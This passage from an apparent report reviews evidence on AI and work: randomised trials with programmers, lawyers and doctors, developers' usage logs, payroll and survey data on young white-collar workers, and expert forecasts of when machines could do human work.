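METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers now took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) calls these results an unreliable signal, mainly because many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

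Some people refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to put up with the inconvenience.

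A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if participants withhold the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a programmer's tasks would all take equally long by hand, and AI cuts the time for 30% of them by three-quarters and the time for the rest by 5%. The true saving is 26%, but if the programmer keeps the first group out of the trial, researchers will measure 5%.

METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably lower bounds, and that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026. That seems right, although the refusals alone don't prove it, because the participants in the first trial also liked working with AI even though it slowed them down.

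The trial also had trouble measuring time. Programmers with several agents running often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Future trials could avoid some of these problems by giving everyone the same tasks, but this would make the work less realistic.

Time saved on a task is also different from value gained. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) considers an estimate that Claude cuts the time for the tasks people bring to it by 80%. Under standard assumptions, this would imply about 17% more output overall. METR thinks even that is probably too high, because those queries may not represent the broader O*NET tasks they belong to. Counting output can also be misleading. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* describes research in which programmers with AI wrote much more code, but the amount of new software they released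 rose by less.

### Law students and court files

Successive trials in law show how quickly results can become outdated. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently. By the time the article was published in print, OpenAI had released its reasoning model o1-preview.

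*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested o1-preview and Vincent AI, a tool that looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The 127 students in the trial (Michigan Law, 2025) each did six tasks, such as drafting a contract or analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent. This time AI clearly improved quality. It also raised productivity in five of the six tasks, by 50% to 130%. The tasks were not identical to those in the GPT-4 trial, so the newer tools may not account for the whole difference.

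This trial was also out of date when a journal published it in 2026. METR's time horizon for leading models has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a trial published eighteen months after its experiments will have tested models about four doublings behind the best ones. This trial's estimate of the time saved is probably too low for current models. Findings about how people learn or misjudge their own speed may stay accurate for longer, since they depend partly on the people.

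*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a task that courts badly need help with. When a person is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can rule for the creditor by default, but it must first check that the paperwork meets the law's requirements. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court have about four minutes to check each case file, which averages 55 pages. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

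Researchers built an assistant that assesses each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the original documents. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On requirements that involved a lot of searching, the assistant cut errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students had more time than court staff do, so the researchers think the benefits in a real court could be greater.

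The highlighting speeds up checking because a reviewer can read one marked line instead of searching 55 pages for it. It helps less when the assistant reports that a document is missing, because the reviewer may have to search the whole file to confirm that.

Trials in medicine have tested similar help from AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In 2025 Paul Lukac and colleagues reported a trial at UCLA with 238 doctors, who used one of two commercial scribes or neither. One scribe cut the time doctors spent on notes by about 10% compared with the group that had none. The other scribe's effect was too small to distinguish from chance, so a hospital can't assume that a result for one product applies to its competitor.

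### Ninety days with a patent assistant

Most trials last a few hours and measure what people produce while they have AI. *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months and then tested them without AI. The researchers randomly gave 90 of the lawyers a drafting assistant built by Google. Two lawyers from an independent firm graded each piece of work without knowing who had used AI. *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the paper, gives the details of the three tests.

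| Test | Who could use AI | Lawyers (assistant / control) | Difference in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a patent, day 10 | Assistant group | 70 / 35 | +0.34 standard deviations |
| Draft another patent, day 90 | Assistant group | 67 / 31 | +0.38 standard deviations |
| Correct a flawed draft, day 90 | Nobody | 62 / 29 | Seniors +0.45; juniors no average gain |

If the scores followed a bell curve, a gain of 0.38 standard deviations would mean that a randomly chosen draft from the assistant group scored higher than one from the control group about 61% of the time. This improvement is useful, but a client comparing two drafts might easily miss it. Junior lawyers (those with less than seven years' experience) gained more than senior lawyers on the drafting tests.

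The unaided test reversed that pattern. Seniors who had worked with the assistant were better at correcting the flawed draft than those who hadn't. Juniors were no better on average, but Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* reports that more of them scored high and more scored low. Autor told Fortune that AI was a "performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*).

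The finding about juniors rests on only 24 people who took the unaided test, seven of them in the control group, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate gain or loss. Of the 133 lawyers who started, 91 completed everything, according to *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* (Nordqvist, 2026). Google paid for the study, employed six of its seven authors and was a client of the firms. Blind grading makes it hard for those interests to affect the scores, but they could still have influenced the choice of tests.

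Another trial had a more encouraging result for beginners. Using AI in the early stages did not reduce law students' later understanding of the legal principles involved. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* says that about 100 students took part, and Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* lists Daniel Schwarcz and three other law professors at the university as the study's authors. The two results are compatible, because a student may understand the problem she has just worked on with AI without developing the judgement to find mistakes in somebody else's draft.

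A firm that relies on people to check AI's work will still need experienced reviewers in ten years, unless the AI no longer needs checking by then. Those reviewers can only come from today's juniors.

### Novices doing experts' work

AI could also threaten an expert's job by enabling lower-paid workers to do it. Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Task Expansion with Generative AI* with 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. On tasks deliberately set beyond the apprentices' training, AI raised performance by 26 to 31 percentage points. Immediately afterwards, apprentices who had used AI understood the tasks no worse than those who had worked without it.

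Such help has limits. *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, describes a trial with 573 participants. The researchers gave some consultants ChatGPT and training in using it for data science, a subject outside their expertise, and set problems that ChatGPT could not solve by itself. These consultants did better than those without ChatGPT but worse than expert data scientists. When they later answered technical questions without it, they showed no sign of having learnt anything.

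The effect of AI also depends on the kind of task. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (2026) reports a trial with 128 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company. AI made them faster at acquiring, packaging and creating knowledge. It improved the quality of packaging and creation, most of all for weaker performers, but lowered the quality of acquisition. This may be because workers can judge whether a summary reads well more easily than whether an unfamiliar fact is true.

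People also differ in how well they check a model's answers. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had participants teach themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. Skill at drawing out, filtering and verifying the model's answers predicted who gained most, while grades and prior knowledge did not. People who lacked this skill gained little or did worse. In a trial at the Chinese company Alibaba, a support assistant sped up replies, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026) also found signs that it disrupted the best workers' routines.

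### A person, a machine or both

These trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. Everyone keeps their job during the trial, so the results measure how much AI helps people do their work. They can also suggest that fewer people might be enough to do the same work. In *The Cybernetic Teammate* (2026), an experiment at Procter & Gamble, individuals with AI developed product ideas about as well as two-person teams without it. To find out whether the remaining person adds anything, researchers also have to test the AI alone.

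In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors a set of difficult diagnostic cases. Doctors with their usual reference sources scored 74%, and those who also had GPT-4 scored 76%. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt written by the researchers, scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with the usual sources. Many of the doctors evidently failed to use good advice. However, the cases were written summaries, so somebody had already questioned and examined the patient and decided what to record.

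In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone reviewed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

A little algebra shows why. Let *a* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *c* the share of its mistakes that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. Together they get

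*a*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

of the cases right, which is better than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *as*. Suppose the person spoils 5% of the right answers. If the AI is right 60% of the time, the person has to catch only 7.5% of its mistakes to be worth having. At 90% the figure is 45%. Above about 95%, the person lowers accuracy even by catching every mistake. Reviewers can still be worthwhile if they catch the most expensive errors, or if the law requires a person to take responsibility, but a more accurate AI needs a more discerning reviewer.

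Alibaba has tested an arrangement closer to handing over the work, in which an AI agent answers customers while an employee supervises. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes the experiment, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats over 17 days in August 2024. The 302 workers in the treatment group supervised the agent on chats it was eligible to handle and dealt with the rest themselves. The other 345 handled every chat themselves. Staffing needs depend mainly on how many chats one person can supervise and how often that person has to step in, and both could change as supervisors get used to the agent. Alibaba began giving the system to all its workers the day after the experiment ended, so there was no control group for a longer comparison.

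## Records of use and employment

Outside experiments, people and companies decide how to use AI. AI developers log what customers ask for, pollsters and statistical agencies ask who uses AI, and payroll records show who has a job. By late 2026, use was growing fast, especially among people who already had access. Employment had hardly changed for most workers, but it had fallen for young people in occupations highly exposed to AI. Economists disagree about how much of that fall AI caused.

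### What people ask the models to do

Anthropic and OpenAI publish statistics from their own logs. Anthropic (2026) has Claude answer questions about anonymised conversations, such as how complex the task was, how much Claude decided for itself and whether it succeeded, so the resulting figures rest on a model's judgements. The logs show the task but don't reliably show the person's job. For example, a conversation about a lease may come from a lawyer or a tenant.

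Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) covers conversations in its chat app and in Cowork, an agent for office work, and classes about 35% of them as personal on weekdays and just under half at weekends. Work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), explanations (9%), emails (7%), and analyses and summaries (6%). Coding was the largest use in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of use on Claude.ai, down from 24% three months earlier, so people were using it for more varied tasks.

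Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input. In September 2025, it reported that 77% of conversations were automated among businesses that had connected their own software to Claude, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, where people type their requests. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that augmentation, in which the user works on the task with Claude, had become slightly more common in both settings.

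This definition of automation is loose. Someone who asks Claude to edit an email, and then to make it more casual, counts as automating the task, even though she had to read and reject the first version. The log ends with the conversation, so it doesn't record whether she rewrote the email before sending it.

How much people delegate depends heavily on the product. The median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a blog post or article takes 13 exchanges. In Claude Code, an agent built for programmers, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. On Anthropic's autonomy scale of 1 to 5, Claude Code averages 0.37 points higher than chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of that difference comes from people delegating more within the same kinds of task. A gap remains when the products run the same model, which suggests that delegation could grow considerably without better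 models.

People seem less likely to hand the best-paid work over to AI entirely. Conversations with Claude about tasks from the best-paid third of occupations use about twice as many tokens as those about tasks from the lowest-paid third, partly because Claude writes more and partly because users take 1.5 times as many turns. Anthropic interprets this as augmentation, since the person stays involved.

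*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) is an OpenAI study of the logs of Codex, an agent that began as a programming tool. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and fastest outside software development. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. The share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold, though these users were counted whether or not the agent succeeded. Johnston and colleagues also report that OpenAI's median legal employee generated 13 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, but output tokens don't measure how much work was done.

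A later OpenAI study, Elliott Mokski and Suproteem Sarkar's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (December 2026), looked at how business customers choose between models. Between April 20 and November 22, weekly requests to frontier reasoning models per active business user rose by a factor of 3.5, while requests to all models rose by a factor of 1.4, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The frontier models' share of requests therefore rose by a factor of 2.5 (3.5 divided by 1.4), so it can't have been above 40% in April. Most of the growth in frontier requests therefore came from people sending stronger models the kinds of requests that had previously gone to weaker ones. They may have been attempting harder work, or simply choosing the newest model available.

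Mokski and Sarkar also compared 19 kinds of department. The frontier models' share of use tended to grow faster in those where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval. The correlation was 0.34, so benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variation between departments. With only 19 departments, a correlation this size could easily arise by chance.

### Why adoption figures differ

Surveys of the wider economy suggest less dramatic change. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37%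 of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, unchanged from before.

These figures can all be right because the Census Bureau counts businesses, and most businesses are small. If a town has one employer of 910 people and nine shops of ten people each, and only the large employer uses AI, 10% of businesses use it but 91% of employees work for a business that does.

Employees also use AI without being told to. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), the economists Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven highly exposed occupations in late 2024. Where employers neither encouraged chatbots nor provided tools or training, about 40% of workers had used one at work, and 7% did so daily. Where employers did all three, 93% had used one, and 28% did so daily. Managers who answer surveys on behalf of a business may not know about use that the business has not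 encouraged or supported.

The results also depend on what counts as "use". Gallup's 53% includes someone who asked a chatbot three questions all year, and only about three in ten of that group are daily users. McKinsey's question about profit sets a much higher bar, because saved time raises profit only if the company sells more or spends less. An accountant who finishes early and spends the afternoon tidying old files has become more productive, but the company's profit hasn't changed.

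OpenAI's 3.5-fold growth figure covers people already active on its business plans, so that growth could continue for years while the share of businesses using AI stayed the same. Developers' surveys of their own users have a similar bias. Of about 9,700 people in Anthropic's survey, roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematical occupations, compared with 4% of US workers, and only 12% were women. None of these sources measures the share of a company's work that AI completes without anyone having to fix it, which is the most important quantity for judging handover.

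### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI has reduced employment comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs*, and compared workers of different ages.

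Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap. Because the young group is less than a tenth of the sample, the overall effect is small. Total employment at the sampled firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

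Most of the young workers' shortfall comes from reduced hiring. The rate at which they leave or lose their jobs fell after 2022, and it fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay has barely diverged, but the payroll data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid office jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's usage data. Young workers' employment did worse in occupations where people mostly use Claude for automation, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation of automation. The effect shrinks with age. Augmentation is not associated with worse employment for young workers, and is associated with small gains for workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because high interest rates or poor schooling would not obviously do more harm in jobs where people hand whole tasks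 to Claude. But the measure relies on a model's classification of its own conversations, and the occupations with more automation may be alike in other ways.

The result is least robust to adjusting for education. With no adjustments, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduces this to 9 points. Something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt the job market for young graduates. Or AI may be best at replacing what people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The payroll data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

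In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 2 points from 2022 to 2024, too small to distinguish from zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs for the young grew much faster than other jobs in the Census survey but somewhat slower at ADP's clients. The decline is therefore better established for law firms, banks and software companies than for the economy as a whole. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim to have estimated what AI caused.

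### Danish workplaces with and without chatbots

Exposure ratings can't show which employers actually use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard could check because Statistics Denmark linked their survey answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings and hours. They compared adopters with similar non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. For example, if adopters' earnings had risen by 6% and non-adopters' by 5%, the estimated effect would be one percentage point.

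The study's estimates of the effects on earnings and hours centre on zero, and they rule out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found the same for intensive users, for workers who reported large gains and for early-career jobs.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the American pattern in Denmark, with early-career employment falling in exposed occupations. But the firms that encouraged chatbot use had not cut hiring of young people any more than other firms had. This is a serious problem for the simplest explanation, that firms adopt AI and then need fewer junior workers.

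The Danish comparison does not rule out every role for AI. A firm could stop hiring because it expects to use AI later, or because a competitor with AI has taken its customers, and in both cases the decline would appear at a firm that hadn't adopted AI. The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, when most people were using chatbots that answered questions. Agents that carry out a day's work could have different effects. American evidence is mixed. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell furthest, by about 19%, in the states that use Claude most, but states differ in many other ways. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not repeat the Danish comparison because ADP keeps the identities of firms in its data secret.

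### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, did a broader study with RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the study's main finding, that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs but would have had 33.4 million if employment had kept to its path from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say that the missing workers were never hired.

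The 1.5 million shortfall is measured against an assumed growth trend, so it depends on the trend chosen. If the assumed growth rate were half a percentage point higher for seven years, the gap would grow by about 1.2 million. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and found a shortfall of roughly 3 million, or 8%. He must have counted a larger group as well as using different years, because a shortfall of 3 million that equals 8% implies a trend level of more than 37 million jobs.

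The 700,000 fall is harder to dispute because it does not depend on a trend line. Data on output give better evidence of its cause. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes Levanon's analysis of a core group of white-collar industries that account for about 20% of US employment. Employment in these industries had fallen 1.9% since November 2022, but their output had kept growing. A collapse in demand would have reduced both. Companies that automate tasks would show this pattern, but so would companies that had hired too many people in 2021 and could let some go without producing less.

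### The case for little effect so far

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises his evidence. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. Unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. McCrory also noted that no occupation in O*NET has all of its tasks handled by Claude. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

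McCrory's comparison and the payroll study can both be correct, because unemployment by occupation is a good way to detect layoffs but a poor way to detect unfilled entry-level posts. US statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job. A graduate who fails to find a first job in accounting has no last job, so she does not count as an unemployed accountant. If she works in a café instead, she counts as employed.

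*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026; National Bureau of Economic Research working paper 34836) surveys almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Most of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives were answering from memory, and few would know how many people they would have hired without AI.

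Others base their argument on the size of the change. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) notes that the most threatened jobs make up a small share of employment, and that large sectors have often shrunk while the labour market stayed healthy. *Frozen job ladder*, by economists at the Canadian bank RBC, argues that it is too early to speak of a structural break. They would expect a structural break to raise productivity growth above 3% a year, as the spread of computers and the internet did, but the latest quarterly figure they cite was an annual rate of 0.8%.

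### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage hiring, so they could explain the timing. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, their estimate for young workers fell only from 17.9 points to 17.8. The gap also kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. However, the sensitivity measure comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software companies.

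Pandemic over-hiring can explain part of the fall. Exposed occupations boomed in 2020, when people could do office work from home, and young workers' employment in them rose 13 points relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since dropped by 30 points. The first 13 points of that drop reversed the boom by about November 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the result, so earlier over-hiring in the technology industry can't fully explain the fall.

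Offshoring is harder to assess. Once a company has learnt to manage people remotely, it can hire them in a cheaper country. But the payroll data show the same gap among jobs that are hard to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. Peter John Lambert and a co-author found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI and junior hiring in data from online professional profiles and job advertisements. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed that method as closely as they could with payroll data and still found the link. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data, and nobody has yet shown which data set is more accurate.

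Employers may also be reacting to what they expect AI to do. Training a junior is an investment. Suppose a new analyst costs a firm $30,000 more than she brings in during her first year, then brings in $15,000 more than she costs in each of the next three. Over four years the firm gains $15,000. If its managers believe AI will take over her job after two years, they expect to lose $15,000 and don't hire her, even if today's AI can't do any of her work. The firm keeps its experienced staff, whose training it has already paid for.

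Employers' expectations about AI would explain why the fall is in hiring, why it affects the young and why it appears in Danish firms that hadn't adopted it. The executives in the NBER survey expected AI to reduce their employment by 0.7% over three years. But direct evidence is scarce, since firms rarely record why they didn't advertise a job. Managers could also blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

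| Cause | What should happen if it is the main one | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Hiring recovers as borrowing gets cheaper, with or without AI | Hiring by firms with large and small debts |
| Pandemic over-hiring | The decline stops once firms are back to their earlier size | Each firm's headcount in 2019, 2022 and now |
| Offshoring | The missing jobs appear in other countries | Multinational companies' payrolls by country |
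| Expected AI | Hiring falls before use rises, and recovers if AI disappoints | Dated hiring plans and budgets |
| AI already in use | Hiring falls after firms delegate the tasks concerned, while output holds up | Usage logs matched to payrolls by firm, task and month |

Several of these causes probably operate together. Matching logs to payrolls would be the biggest step forward, because records of what firms delegate to AI are currently held by developers, separately from payroll companies' records of whom those firms hire. Even with matched records, growing firms may adopt AI sooner, which would make it look as if AI had caused their hiring. An AI developer could avoid this problem by offering a large discount to randomly chosen firms and comparing their later hiring with that of firms charged full price.

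### Why employment lags behind ability

A company can reduce its workforce by cutting hiring long before it dismisses anyone. If an office of 100 people loses ten a year and hires only eight, its headcount falls by 2% but its hiring falls by 20%. If it needed only 80 people, it could reach that number in about two years by hiring nobody. Because new hires are so often young, young people would feel the change well before it showed up in statistics on total employment. Layoffs may be starting too, since a California study that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite found tentative signs of higher layoff rates among exposed graduates.

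Workers also put saved time into other work before it affects staffing. In the Danish survey, 85% of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. In workplaces with an AI initiative, about 17% of users had taken on entirely new tasks because of chatbots, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use. *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (OpenAI, 2026) describes people who use AI for tasks outside their occupation, some of which become a regular part of their work. Employment statistics still count a marketing manager who now does her own data analysis as a marketing manager, and they don't record the analyst her company never hired.

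Even a real effect of AI on employment would be hard to see in national totals this early. Korinek and colleagues' estimates imply that AI had a part in only about 1.4% of the US economy's tasks in mid-2026. If AI had done all of that work alone, and no new work had replaced it, employment would be about 1.4% lower. Interest rates or a change in immigration could produce a difference of that size.

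Good data also take time to collect. Humlum and Vestergaard's records cover the two years after the release of ChatGPT. A study that followed firms for as long after they adopted agents in autumn 2026 could not begin its analysis until late 2028.

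## Surveys, forecasting panels and their past accuracy

Companies and governments have to plan before such studies appear, so many rely on forecasts. Since 2016, researchers have collected forecasts from thousands of AI scientists, economists and people with a good record of predicting world events. The median dates for when machines will be able to do people's work range from the early 2030s to 2116. Part of that range reflects real disagreement, but much of it comes from how researchers worded the questions and combined the answers.

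### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has published three surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first, from 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest, from October 2023. The 2025 journal version of that paper (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares all three.

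The surveys use two definitions of machines overtaking people. "High-level machine intelligence" exists when machines, without human help, can do "every task better and more cheaply" than people. "Full automation of labor" is reached when, for every occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and at lower cost than people. Both 2023 definitions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so the table compares different groups from the same pool of researchers.

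| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of every task | Even chance of every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines doing every task better than people hardly changed in six years, then moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. The gap between the dates in the two columns is larger than any change over time. It is also hard to justify, since a machine that does every task better than people should be able to do the tasks that make up any job.

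Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents gave a later date for occupations than for tasks. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just imagined a surgeon's working day may remember duties they wouldn't think of when reading the phrase "every task". If so, the later date reflects more thought about what jobs involve, but nobody has tested this.

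The format of the answer also affected the forecasts. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a given development. The others gave the chance for fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the median answers from the 2023 survey. Respondents who named years gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 20 years. Those given fixed periods put the chance at 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. For machines doing every occupation, respondents who named years gave a 50% chance within 70 years, while those given fixed periods gave only a 10% chance within 50 years. Grace and colleagues weight the two formats equally because there is no good evidence about which is more accurate.

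### How thousands of answers become one date

Grace and colleagues fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers, then average everyone's probabilities for each year. The headline date is the year this average reaches 50%.

The average forecast can differ greatly from the typical researcher's view. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by 2060 at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean is about 32%, but the median is 5%. In the real answers about occupations, most people likewise gave very low probabilities for 2060 and a minority gave high ones. Some respondents gave dates centuries away or said "never", so the average probability of automating every occupation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

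Adamczewski pooled the two questions and took medians instead. This gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He has very low confidence that medians are better than means here, and recommends showing the spread of opinion either way. The middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. He also found that other writers had reported the 2047 date for tasks far more often than the 2116 date for occupations, so many readers have probably seen only the earlier date.

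Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 took part, although checks found little bias. In 2016, respondents who had studied as undergraduates in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. Both groups read the same research, so technical knowledge seems unlikely to explain the 44-year difference.

No newer round seems to have appeared, though Katja Grace wrote in July 2025 that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon", in the forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). The 2023 respondents had seen GPT-4 but none of the agents described earlier.

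### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute asks the same panel new questions every month, which makes it easier to see how their views change. The panel's 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Members of the public also answer, as do "superforecasters", who scored near the top in forecasting tournaments about world events.

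In 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 10%. Experts also gave a share that they thought AI had a 75% chance of exceeding, with a median of 9%. An hour in which someone drafts a letter with a chatbot counts as assisted, so the forecast is mainly about AI helping workers and could come true without any job losses.

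The questionnaire gave current use as 2%, which may have affected respondents' answers. That figure came from a study whose estimate was later revised to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. An expert who reached 18% by expecting ninefold growth from 2% would have answered 37% if the questionnaire had shown the midpoint.

Another question in the same survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked each expert what share of the panel would choose each description in 2030. On average, they expected 23% to choose the rapid one. The first version of the paper misreported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, which the Institute later corrected. The two differ because an expert could be almost certain that progress won't be rapid and still expect a quarter of the panel to disagree. The question also had no option below "slow", which already included considerable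 advances.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) deals more directly with office work. The AI system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. It may cost up to five times as much to run as the human labour. The event counts as having happened when more than half the panel agrees that such a system exists.

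The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

The dates are later without the assumption that it happens this century. If there is an 80% chance that it happens this century, and a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 given that it does, the overall chance by 2050 is only 40%. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065, so their unconditional date is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines the medians of separate answers.

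### Individual forecasters and Metaculus

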